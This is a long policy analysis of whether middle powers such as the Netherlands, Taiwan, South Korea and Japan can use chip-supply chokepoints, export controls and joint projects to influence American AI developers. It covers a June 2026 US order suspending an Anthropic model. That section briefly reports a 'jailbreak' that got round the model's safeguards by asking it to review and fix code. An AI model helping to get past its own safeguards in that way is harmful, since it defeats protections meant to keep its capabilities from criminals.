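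Taiwan could use its position to monitor the AI industry as well as to cut off its chip supply. TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, knows how many AI chips each customer has ordered months before the chips reach a data centre. A government with access to TSMC's order book could probably learn more about the industry's expansion plans than most regulators know today.

### The steps in making an AI chip

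Nvidia designs AI chips, and other companies manufacture them. The manufacturer coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, and a lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto it. The manufacturer then washes away the photoresist that the light has softened, etches the exposed silicon, and repeats the process many times.

Printing finer patterns on a chip requires light of a shorter wavelength. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light of 193 nanometres, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a study based on interviews with former American and Dutch officials, explains that the Dutch company ASML makes every EUV machine in the world, about 70 a year, and has Japan's Nikon as its only competitor in DUV immersion. An EUV machine produces its light by firing a laser at droplets of tin 50,000 times a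 second. Only the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors that direct this light.

ASML began investing in EUV around 1996, and chipmakers first used it for mass production in 2019. Canon has tried to avoid the light source by stamping patterns onto the wafer, but has not found stamps that last. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, but that it had not made a working chip and probably would not before 2028.

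The next step is fabrication. TSMC makes 90 percent of the world's advanced chips, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. Samsung and Intel can also make them, but neither has enough capacity to take over TSMC's orders. New plants take years to build. Even with its experience and generous American subsidies, TSMC announced its first plant in Arizona in May 2020 and did not begin volume production there until late 2024.

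An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor so that data can reach it quickly. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung made roughly four-fifths of it in 2025, and the American company Micron made nearly all the rest. Even an experienced manufacturer can struggle to make this memory. Samsung announced a twelve-layer version in February 2024, but it reportedly did not pass Nvidia's tests until September 2025.

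Japanese companies make about nine-tenths of the photoresist for advanced chips, and two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, make around half of the world's silicon wafers. Japan tested this leverage in July 2019, when it tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other chemicals to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. South Korean companies found other sources of one chemical, hydrogen fluoride, within months. They bought photoresist from a Belgian plant that a Japanese company partly owned, and no major chip plant had to stop. South Korea also began paying its own companies to make the chemicals, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

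| Product | Main suppliers | Rough time to replace them | Who can stop exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML (all) | A decade or more | Netherlands; United States and Germany through parts |
| Advanced chips | TSMC (90%) | Three to five years | Taiwan; United States through software and tools |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (about 80%) | Two to three years | South Korea; United States through software and tools |
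| Advanced photoresist | Japanese companies (about 90%) | Months for some types, years for the finest | Japan |

The replacement times are estimates based on these episodes, and an emergency programme might shorten them. All four governments can refuse export licences for goods with both civilian and military uses. The Dutch controls of 2023 are based on a provision of EU law that lets a member state restrict such exports for reasons of public security or human rights. A government that wanted to use export controls to slow the training of AI models would have to justify them under laws like these.

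The Dutch government would also have trouble singling out one developer. ASML sells machines to TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia, which sells them to Microsoft, which rents computing power to OpenAI. Refusing ASML a licence would affect all of TSMC's customers, including phone makers. To reach OpenAI alone, the government would have to set conditions on the use of chips made with ASML's machines and persuade companies in other countries to enforce them.

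### How long a supply cut takes to work

A supply cut slows a developer's growth but does not reduce its present capability, because the chips already in its data centres keep running. The effect depends on which product the supplier withholds.

Epoch AI finds that chip sales have doubled every nine months. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power has grown at the same rate and equals 1 today. If the supply of lithography machines were not cut, the stock would be 2^(t/9) after *t* months. The latest quarter would have added about 0.21 (1 − 2^(−1/3)). If chipmakers received no more machines but kept production at that level, the stock would rise by about 0.21 each quarter.

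| What suppliers withhold | Stock after one year | Stock after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| New lithography machines | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| All new AI chips | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Withholding chipmaking machines reduces the stock of AI chips by only about a quarter in the first year. The real effect is probably smaller, because chipmakers could finish installing machines they already have, switch production from phone chips to AI chips, and adopt better designs. Cutting off finished chips or memory would take effect much sooner, but it would not take away models that developers have already released.

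China has been cut off from EUV machines since 2019, when the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of one there. Chinese chipmakers instead bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). They probably have more than 300 in operation. By exposing each wafer several times, they can make Huawei's Ascend AI chips with these machines, though at higher cost and with more defects. Seven years after the ban, China trails the United States but still makes AI chips.

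Refusing to service machines would also affect existing production. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says yields would fall 12 to 18 months after servicing stopped, and that China has stockpiled about three years' worth of machines, but gives no source for either figure. Critics of a servicing ban think Chinese engineers might take the machines apart and learn to maintain or copy them. ASML can reportedly disable its EUV machines remotely, which would stop production at once, but customers would be unlikely to trust a supplier that had done this in peacetime.

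The supplier loses its sales immediately, but the customer does not become seriously short of computing power until a year or more later. The customer's government can retaliate throughout that time.

### The Dutch lithography controls

The negotiations over DUV machines between 2022 and 2024 provide the most detailed evidence on whether a supplier state can resist Washington. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of American chipmaking equipment to China and asked its allies to do the same. President Biden discussed the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, in January 2023, and the two governments reached an unpublished agreement later that month.

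The Dutch introduced a licence requirement for exports of ASML's best DUV machines in June 2023, but kept approving shipments until January 2024. Twenty-one machines reportedly went to China in October 2023 and sixteen in November. China's share of ASML's sales doubled in a year to 29 percent. American officials complained, Prime Minister Rutte reprimanded ASML's chief executive, and the Dutch revoked some of the licences. The United States had also claimed authority over exports of somewhat older models, and in September 2024 the Dutch adopted matching rules so that their own officials would license those exports.

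Dylan's more favourable reading of these events is that the Dutch used ASML to win concessions. The October 2022 rules hurt American companies first, and the official in charge of the rules called this a "down payment" to show allies that America would share the cost. The Dutch also gained a year in which ASML could keep selling. But the two sides had agreed the timetable in advance, and the United States would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected this to hurt Chinese chipmaking.

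The United States could also have imposed the controls without the Dutch. Under its foreign direct product rule, the Commerce Department can restrict goods made abroad with American technology. ASML develops its EUV light sources in San Diego, has a large research site in Connecticut and makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. One American official called the rule a "pistol on the table". The officials Dylan interviewed said they had held back from acting alone mainly because Biden valued alliances. Some also feared that allies would remove American parts from their products. None mentioned the risk of Dutch retaliation.

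The Dutch never threatened to withhold EUV machines, and former officials may underestimate in hindsight a threat they never faced. The Dutch also shared some of Washington's concerns about China, so the talks don't show what would have happened if they had resisted fully. Still, none of the American officials mentioned a fear of losing access to ASML, which would be surprising if anyone in Washington had been worried about it.

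Dylan concludes that a chokepoint gives a middle power leverage under three conditions. The stronger state must have no easy substitute, it must lose more from a cut-off than the middle power does, and the middle power must be able to withstand retaliation long enough. The Netherlands meets the first condition but probably fails the third, since Washington could retaliate by targeting ASML's American suppliers, Dutch banks or NATO's defence of Europe. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan are in no better a position. North American customers provide about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue, Taiwan depends on American weapons, and the United States keeps tens of thousands of troops in both Japan and South Korea.

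American demands have since grown. The US Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, is a bill that would give allied suppliers 150 days to adopt American restrictions on sales and servicing in China. If they did not, the United States would claim jurisdiction over their machines and impose the restrictions itself. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that machines from ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron rely on some American technology, so companies that disobeyed could face fines or lose that technology. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in April, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026).

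The bill could put up to $9 billion of ASML's Chinese sales at risk, IO+ reports. ASML might also face heavy penalties in China, which has threatened foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told parliament in late November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". The bill had not become law by then. The Dutch were defending ASML's right to sell to China, and nobody in The Hague was publicly proposing to sell less to America.

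### Nexperia and Chinese retaliation

The Netherlands had a similar experience with China over much simpler chips. Nexperia, which is based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes cheap components that carmakers use in large numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister ordered Nexperia and its 30 subsidiaries and offices not to change their assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Says Hasn’t Heard Back From Nexperia’s Dutch HQ After Seeking Talks*. The government feared that Wingtech would move Nexperia's technology and production to China. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive and put Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management.

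Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia's chief executive would probably have to leave for the company to avoid American export restrictions. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

China then banned exports of the chips that Nexperia packaged in Dongguan. Packaging is one of the less sophisticated steps in making a chip, but Nexperia had no other plant that could quickly do so much of it. Carmakers soon ran short of chips. The Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it, and China eased its ban. China could withstand the dispute longer because the shortage mainly hurt car factories abroad.

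But Wingtech did not get Nexperia back, because the minister could not withdraw the court's measures. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation and kept those measures in force, according to Rechtspraak's *Ruling Nexperia Enterprise Chamber*. IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026) says the investigation could last until August 2029. In November Nexperia sued Wingtech, which said the claim was for $2 billion. The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages* describes Nexperia as still split along national lines. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), the court-appointed managers were looking for investors that month, and Wingtech said they had suggested separating the Chinese business, a plan they denied.

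A government that cannot reverse a court's decision cannot offer to do so as a concession under pressure. This may be one of the few advantages a middle power has in such disputes, although Nexperia and its customers have suffered heavily as a result.

### Taiwan and American production demands

American governments want TSMC to make more chips in the United States, partly because a Chinese attack on Taiwan could stop most of the world's advanced chip production. Many Taiwanese see the world's dependence on their chips as protection, often called the "silicon shield". The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* says this dependence gives the United States a strong interest in Taiwan's security.

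In March 2025 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion. That September the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed that the United States make half of the chips it needs and Taiwan the other half. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said her government would not agree. In January 2026 the two sides reached a less specific deal, under which Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States, Taiwan's government would guarantee another $250 billion in credit, and American tariffs on most Taiwanese goods would fall to 15 percent. Lutnick then spoke of moving 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, which Cheng called impossible.

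Taiwan got a lower tariff and avoided a fixed production share, and its export rules keep TSMC's newest manufacturing process in Taiwan for a time. This is a better result than most countries of its size could expect. In return, though, it gave up some of its bargaining power, because every plant in Arizona makes America less dependent on Taiwan. Taiwan does not seem to have ever threatened to withhold chips.

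Taiwan was less restrained with South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office under Chinese pressure. In September 2025 Taiwan announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, then suspended them within days, after South Africa asked for talks.

### Pax Silica

The United States has organised many of its suppliers into a coalition. On 12 December 2025 it founded Pax Silica with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and Britain, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). Members promise to cooperate on everything from raw materials to finished chips. Asia Society's *ASEAN hedges with Pax Silica* quotes the coalition's aim to "reduce coercive dependencies", which evidently refers to China. The signatures are non-binding, as Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance in key win* points out.

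The Dutch government signed up to Pax Silica only on 24 June 2026, during the dispute over the MATCH Act, although some accounts list the Netherlands as a founder. In the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026), Sjoerdsma said that membership would strengthen the country's trading position. Taiwan takes part without having signed, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). All four supplier states thus take part in a group led by the country they would have to pressure.

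Pax Silica may also influence how its partners regulate AI. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that 35 countries signed a further declaration, on "AI opportunity", in June, and MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* describes it as a declaration on regulatory policy. The suppliers could in theory form a coalition without the United States that would control nearly every difficult step in making an AI chip. But each would have to trust the others not to accept a separate American offer. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe has weak bargaining power despite ASML because it has no common chip policy.

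### Carnegie's case for chokepoints

Winter-Levy and his colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment consider leverage at a chokepoint valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable in the ones most dangerous for middle powers, when Washington might otherwise cut them off. They also note that Taiwan invested in chips in the early 1980s, long before anyone knew how much chips would matter.

The supplier states have gained from their position. Taiwan got a lower tariff, and US officials listened to the Dutch government in a way they would not have listened to a country without ASML. All four states also earn a great deal from the AI boom, and that income would be worth having even if it brought no political influence.

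There is much less evidence that a chokepoint protects access. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its best models, including for users in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. The order lasted only a short time, so it does not show how Washington would treat these countries in a longer dispute. But American officials could have exempted the four countries from the start if they had feared for their supply of chips and machines.

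Constraining a developer is a more ambitious goal than keeping access to its models. There appears to be no public case of a supplier state using its position against an American AI developer. Japan restricted exports to South Korea, Taiwan restricted exports to South Africa, and the Netherlands acted against a Chinese owner and, under American pressure, against Chinese chipmakers. Outsiders would struggle to detect private warnings to Washington, but any that occurred have had no visible effect on what American companies train.

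Fear of retaliation is only part of the explanation. A government that limited the growth of computing power would also limit the sales of ASML, TSMC or SK Hynix, each among the most valuable companies in its country. It would have to care more about restraining developers than about those sales, and so far none of the four governments has shown that it does.

Carnegie's advice is probably sound as industrial policy if a country chooses its asset carefully. Chatham House recommends auditing supply chains for niches and screening foreign investment so that a rival can't buy the company that fills one. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* warns that a country trying to make everything itself loses opportunities to build influence over others. By Dylan's conditions, the best asset would contain little American technology, and its owner could withhold it without ruining itself.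 Japanese photoresist may meet these conditions better than ASML's machines do.

Threats to a developer's supply, unlike threats to its market, should work best when chips are scarce. During a shortage, a memory maker that turns away one customer loses little, because it can sell to another at the same price. A brief licensing delay could then hurt a developer far more than it hurt the supplier, provided the supplier's government could identify which chips the developer was waiting for and was prepared for the US government's response.

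## The American cut-off of June 2026 and plans for a shared alternative

For most of the second half of June 2026, no customer anywhere could use Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model, because the US government had ordered the company to keep it from foreigners. The government relented within three weeks. By then middle powers saw the risk of depending on American models more clearly, and older plans for an alternative looked more urgent. The most ambitious plan was for several countries to build a frontier model together.

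### From Project Glasswing to the order of 12 June

Anthropic first shared Mythos, under the name Mythos Preview, with about 50 organisations in April 2026. The scheme, Project Glasswing, let them repair their systems before criminals had similar tools. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join.

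The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* names India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among those countries. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also about to get Mythos. Anthropic consulted the US government about the expansion but chose the partners itself, and no foreign government had a right to be included.

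In the second week of June the company released a newer model in two versions, Mythos 5 for selected users and Fable 5 for the public. Fable 5 had extra safeguards and passed questions about cybersecurity or biology to an older model.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to both versions for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered the company's own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic switched off both versions for all its customers.

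Accounts differ on whether Americans lost access, mainly because some describe the order and others describe its effect. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government did not order a general shutdown. But as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains, Anthropic chose not to sort its users by nationality, so American customers lost Fable too. Sorting would have been difficult because many people use a model through another company's software, and Anthropic cannot see who is typing. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, thinks officials wanted a shutdown and used export controls because nothing else would work as quickly.

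The effect on Glasswing partners abroad is less clear. The French technology site Clubic, in *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*, reports that about 150 organisations lost Mythos 5. But Anthropic had promised them the older Mythos Preview and said the order did not affect its other models, so partners that already had Preview could probably keep it.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that on the same day OpenAI said it would first release the new GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved, as the government had requested. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI complied but objected that such oversight "should not become the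 long-term default". The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* announced that Fable would return worldwide the next day.

| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 25 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved American organisations | Partners approved by the administration |
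| From 1 July | Customers worldwide | Approved American organisations | Approved partners at first, with wider release promised |

Foreign organisations thus regained the public model but not the one with the fullest cyber capabilities. When Fable 5 returned, it was still unclear whether the EU would get Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

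### A licence requirement sent by letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs most American export controls. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately tells it that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The legal site Lawfare explains that such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. The department had often used these letters to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, another legal site. But lawyers at the law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

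Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The letter's legal basis looked odd. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in specific countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners from every country. The rules exempt foreigners who are lawful residents of the United States. The department also cited a law that permits interim controls on emerging technology.

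It is also doubtful whether using Fable counts as an export. Under the American rules, releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. Officials have traditionally understood a release as handing over something like source code, whereas a Fable user receives only answers and never sees the model's weights. The government might argue that a rival could collect enough answers to distil the model. That argument is weakened by the same rules, which do not count giving a foreigner a finished program as a release, even though a patient engineer can work backwards from the program to its code.

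Lawfare was more sympathetic and found the legal framework at least "facially plausible". The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the government lifted the order a week later, so the case may never produce a ruling. The Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit, according to an Axios report that Ya Libnan republished as *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

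The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards, that involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said this had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. News reports named Amazon as the source of the warning. Commerce Under Secretary Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's own evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw, and neither side has explained what technical changes ended the ban, so outsiders can't tell whether the danger justified the order.

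### The allied response

The G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June, with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as guests. President Macron welcomed the fact that American officials now took the danger of frontier models seriously, but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that he also argued nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, appealed more gently for shared access, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

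Delegations discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, under which approved countries or companies would keep their access. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reports that the heads of the two companies proposed an American-led coalition to set rules for AI and that Canada supported them, but that the lunch produced nothing binding. Clubic adds that Washington rejected British prime minister Keir Starmer's request for a separate exemption, though this claim seems to rest on one report. If true, the refusal is striking, because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

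Macron had predicted progress within weeks, and the controls ended 13 days after the summit, but there is little sign that the allies ended them. Ghaffary and Eastland report that the key was satisfying the White House that criminals would find it harder to get round the safeguards. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had promised to deal with security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. If foreign pressure had mattered much, some European hospital or Japanese power company should have been among the first to get Mythos 5 back, but the first approvals went only to American organisations. In July the Commission was still negotiating for access to Mythos.

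The allies also did nothing that would have hurt the United States much. Macron promised more money for French AI, which could take years to have any effect. In the last week of June, while the restrictions were still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. Leicht thinks the protests rested on a misunderstanding, because the order concerned domestic cybersecurity and officials had barely considered its effect on allies. On his account, allied governments had no dispute with Washington that a concession could settle.

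American control over releases continued after the order ended. In mid-July a CNBC report, republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), said that the administration had begun deciding which organisations could use new frontier models, a choice developers had previously made. A White House official denied that the administration approved companies' releases. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* later described widespread uncertainty about the administration's trusted-partner programme, even among American companies that wanted to join.

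### Promises of access

A government that fears another cut-off can try to negotiate a guarantee, but to be useful it would have to bind the US government as well as the developer. Anthropic wanted to keep serving its foreign customers in June and still had to cut them off within hours. As Clubic notes, Washington would have defined trusted-partner status and could have withdrawn it unilaterally.

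In November 2026 the United States reached a "Super Intelligence Partnership" with Qatar. It allows exports of American chips worth tens of billions of dollars, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). A developer can switch off a model it runs in its own data centres, but chips that have been delivered keep working if relations deteriorate. The department could presumably still stop later shipments with the same kind of letter it sent to Anthropic.

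A guarantee for models would be more credible if the customer country held a copy of the weights. The developer could place them in a secure data centre there, so that hospitals and ministries could keep using the model after a cut-off. But the copy would soon be out of date, and the developer would worry about theft. Sending weights abroad is also much more clearly an export than answering foreign users' queries, so the arrangement would need the American government's approval from the start.

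A promise of 90 days' notice would be easier to obtain, and would give a bank time to move its work to another model. But the United States would almost certainly insist on an exception for emergencies, and its officials treated the June jailbreak as an emergency.

Guarantees would also be stronger if breaking them were expensive. Leicht recommends making the American AI industry and other countries depend on each other, and still considers this the best option overall, but he doubts that any economic incentive can bind the current administration. The June order supports his doubt, since it interrupted the business of an American company that was valued at $965 billion and preparing to go public. But officials may not have expected Anthropic to switch off Fable for Americans as well, and if so, they might be more careful next time.

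Even a perfect guarantee of access would not restrain a developer. It could make restraint harder, because a country that has negotiated special access has more to lose by fining the company that provides it. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in July that European legislation was "not up for negotiation" in the EU's technology talks with Washington. A country with a smaller market would find it harder to take that position.

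### Joint purchasing and a capability club

Brookings, a Washington think tank, has proposed joint public procurement, in which several governments buy AI for their public services together. The combined contract would be worth more to a developer than any single government's, so the governments could demand better terms.

Suppose ten governments each spend $300 million a year on one developer's models. If they jointly ask for notice before a cut-off and a local copy of the model, and meeting the request would cost the developer $500 million a year, it should agree in order to keep $3 billion in sales. If they ask for changes to training that would cost $5 billion, it should refuse. Joint purchasing can therefore probably improve the terms on which governments use a model, but it is unlikely to change how a developer trains one.

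It also has practical drawbacks. Ten ministries would have to agree on one specification, and France and Canada would want the contract to suit Mistral AI and Cohere. Buying everything from one American company would leave all ten exposed to the same order, so the contract should also require that they can switch quickly to another model. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig advised its clients to find every tool that might pass requests to a restricted model without their knowledge. A joint purchasing office could do this search once for all its members.

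The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, favours a capability club. In economics, a club is a group that shares something and can keep outsiders from using it. This gives countries a reason to join and pay their share, which a general declaration does not. The trusted-partner scheme would have been such a club, with the United States deciding who belonged.

A club of middle powers would have to start with something its members already control, and cyber defence is a plausible candidate. Anthropic says that models like Mythos find flaws faster than people can check and repair them, so members could share engineers and repairs even if only a few had the model. This would be much cheaper than training a rival model. The main difficulty is that the best-equipped members would contribute more than they received, and might prefer a separate arrangement with Washington. Excluding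 others would also make members less secure, because criminals can use an unrepaired hospital system outside the club to attack one inside it.

### The Oxford blueprint

Seven months before the cut-off, twenty-nine researchers and policy specialists argued for a shared frontier model in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). They wrote for "AI bridge powers", countries that have talent, data and some compute but cannot sustain frontier development alone. They think that without a shared model, these countries must either depend on foreign models or go without and accept economic and military weakness. They also warned that a frontier state might restrict access, as the United States later did.

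They do not think open-weight models solve the problem. Some licences forbid military use, and the American or Chinese government might stop developers from publishing models once these become dangerous enough.

The blueprint projects the cost of each year's largest training run and largest cluster of chips, but it does not set a total budget.

| Year | Leading training run | Leading cluster |
|---|---|---|
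| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

The projections assume that the cost of a leading run grows 2.4-fold each year and the cost of a leading cluster 1.9-fold. They leave out salaries, and a developer may need several runs and clusters. Building one cluster of the projected size in 2027 and another in 2028 would cost about $31 billion.

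Even this may be far too little. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's chief executive expected single training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, four to nine times their own figure for that year. Another forecaster they cite expected clusters to cost hundreds of billions by 2028.

The blueprint relies mainly on European public projects for compute. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 graphics processors, and the EU plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Together they would provide more than half a million chips, if all five gigafactories open on time and other users leave enough capacity free. For comparison, one xAI site that Anthropic took over has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. The gigafactories' chips would also be spread across five sites, and Abecassis and colleagues concede that concentrated compute still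 performs somewhat better.

The blueprint notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The hope is that good salaries and a worthwhile purpose would bring many of them home. But the count includes people who left long ago and may not want to return, and citation counts reflect past papers more than recent experience of training large models. The blueprint sets no target for staff numbers, though it cites Meta's difficulties as a sign that compute and data are not enough without a critical mass of leading researchers.

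The governance plan is meant to combine international control with speed. Member states would oversee the project, but appointed managers would run it without waiting for unanimous decisions. Most of the work would take place at a few central sites. There would be fewer sites than members, so some governments would pay for buildings in other countries. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive rights to the models in proportion to their contribution. The founders would decide later whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them.

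Abecassis and colleagues cite CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus as encouraging precedents, though they accept that an AI project would have to move faster. Airbus first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003, more than thirty years after its founding. They also mention ITER, the international fusion reactor, whose record is even less encouraging. Its members signed their agreement in 2006 and now expect research to begin in 2034.

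### What competing would really take

After the cut-off, Leicht wrote that he and other sceptics had dismissed a shared frontier project too readily. He agrees with Abecassis and colleagues that no middle power could do it alone. Governments would have to pay for most of it, because middle powers' private capital markets are too shallow. But he thinks the public debate does not take the scale of the task seriously, and he mocks the idea of building human-level AI in a shared office in Stockholm. He intends his own plan either to be carried out or to prove that nobody will carry it out.

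The blueprint contains little about American resistance, which is central to Leicht's account. He expects Washington to use trade and security cooperation against the project and to offer individual members data centres or exemptions from export controls if they leave. He therefore doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably take part. He would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, and have them commit most of the money, staff and infrastructure in advance so that none of them could easily withdraw.

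This smaller coalition would be more cohesive but would have a serious gap in its chip supply. It would include the Netherlands, but not Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, and it would buy its AI chips from American designers. The blueprint's cost and compute plans assume continued access to these chips, as a note in it acknowledges. The United States could therefore delay the project with export controls, as it used in June, and on a firmer legal basis, because shipping a chip abroad is clearly an export.

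Abecassis and colleagues think the members could spend less than the United States by choosing promising methods that others have neglected. They point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier at lower cost. Leicht would compete only "on what we know to work", which means using an enormous amount of compute. The blueprint's figures support his view. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 H100-equivalents, against 231,000 in China and more than a million in the United States. These totals evidently cover only some of the world's chips, but they suggest that China had about three times as much compute as those six countries together. Chinese developers still trailed by months, even with distillation from American models, so a new project with less compute would need either a better idea than theirs or a lot of luck.

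Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies can prepare for rapid AI progress, advises against trying to build a competing frontier model. The same governments could run several large testing institutes and repair a great deal of vulnerable software for a small part of the $31 billion that two leading clusters would cost. The blueprint responds that data centres, trained staff and good datasets would remain useful even if the model fell short. That is true, but a government that mainly wanted those things could pay for them without promising to reach the frontier.

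### Restraint or another competitor

A shared project might restrain existing developers by giving its members an alternative if they refuse a developer's terms. Abecassis and colleagues expect it to strengthen members' position in negotiations over international rules. The effect would depend on how much better the shared model was than the open-weight models that members can already use for free. If it were about as good, it would mostly protect members in case American and Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights. That protection may be worth having, but a developer would have little new reason to make concessions until that happened.

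A clearly better shared model would make a threat to shut out a foreign developer more believable. In the invented example used earlier, a bloc provides $25 billion of a developer's revenue and demands changes costing $15 billion. If there is a 40 percent chance that the bloc will act, the developer's expected loss is $10 billion, which is too small to make it comply. If the shared model raises that chance to 70 percent, the expected loss rises to $17.5 billion and the developer should comply.

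But a successful shared model would also take customers from the developer. If it had already won a fifth of the developer's sales in the bloc, only $20 billion would be left to threaten. A 70 percent chance of losing that is an expected loss of $14 billion, so the developer would refuse again. The bloc would have most influence when its model was good enough to replace the foreign one but most members still bought the foreign one. That would be hard to sustain after spending tens of billions on an alternative.

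The project could also change what its members want. Abecassis and colleagues hope that its emphasis on reliability would encourage a race to the top, because researchers are scarce and might prefer a responsible employer. There is some reason for doubt, since the chief executive of Mistral AI, the only European company close to the frontier, was among those who asked the EU in 2025 to postpone parts of its AI Act. A publicly owned developer might behave better because it would not need to make a profit, but its managers would still have to show results to the governments that had paid for a place at the frontier.

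The new competitor would give existing developers another reason to hurry. It could help slow them down if its members offered to limit their own training in return for similar limits in the United States and China. The blueprint describes frontier models as valuable in future negotiations, but it does not propose such an exchange. The founders could make this exchange more likely by writing the conditions for stopping the project into its charter before its staff and suppliers have an interest in continuing.

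## South Korea, Singapore and India between the two AI powers

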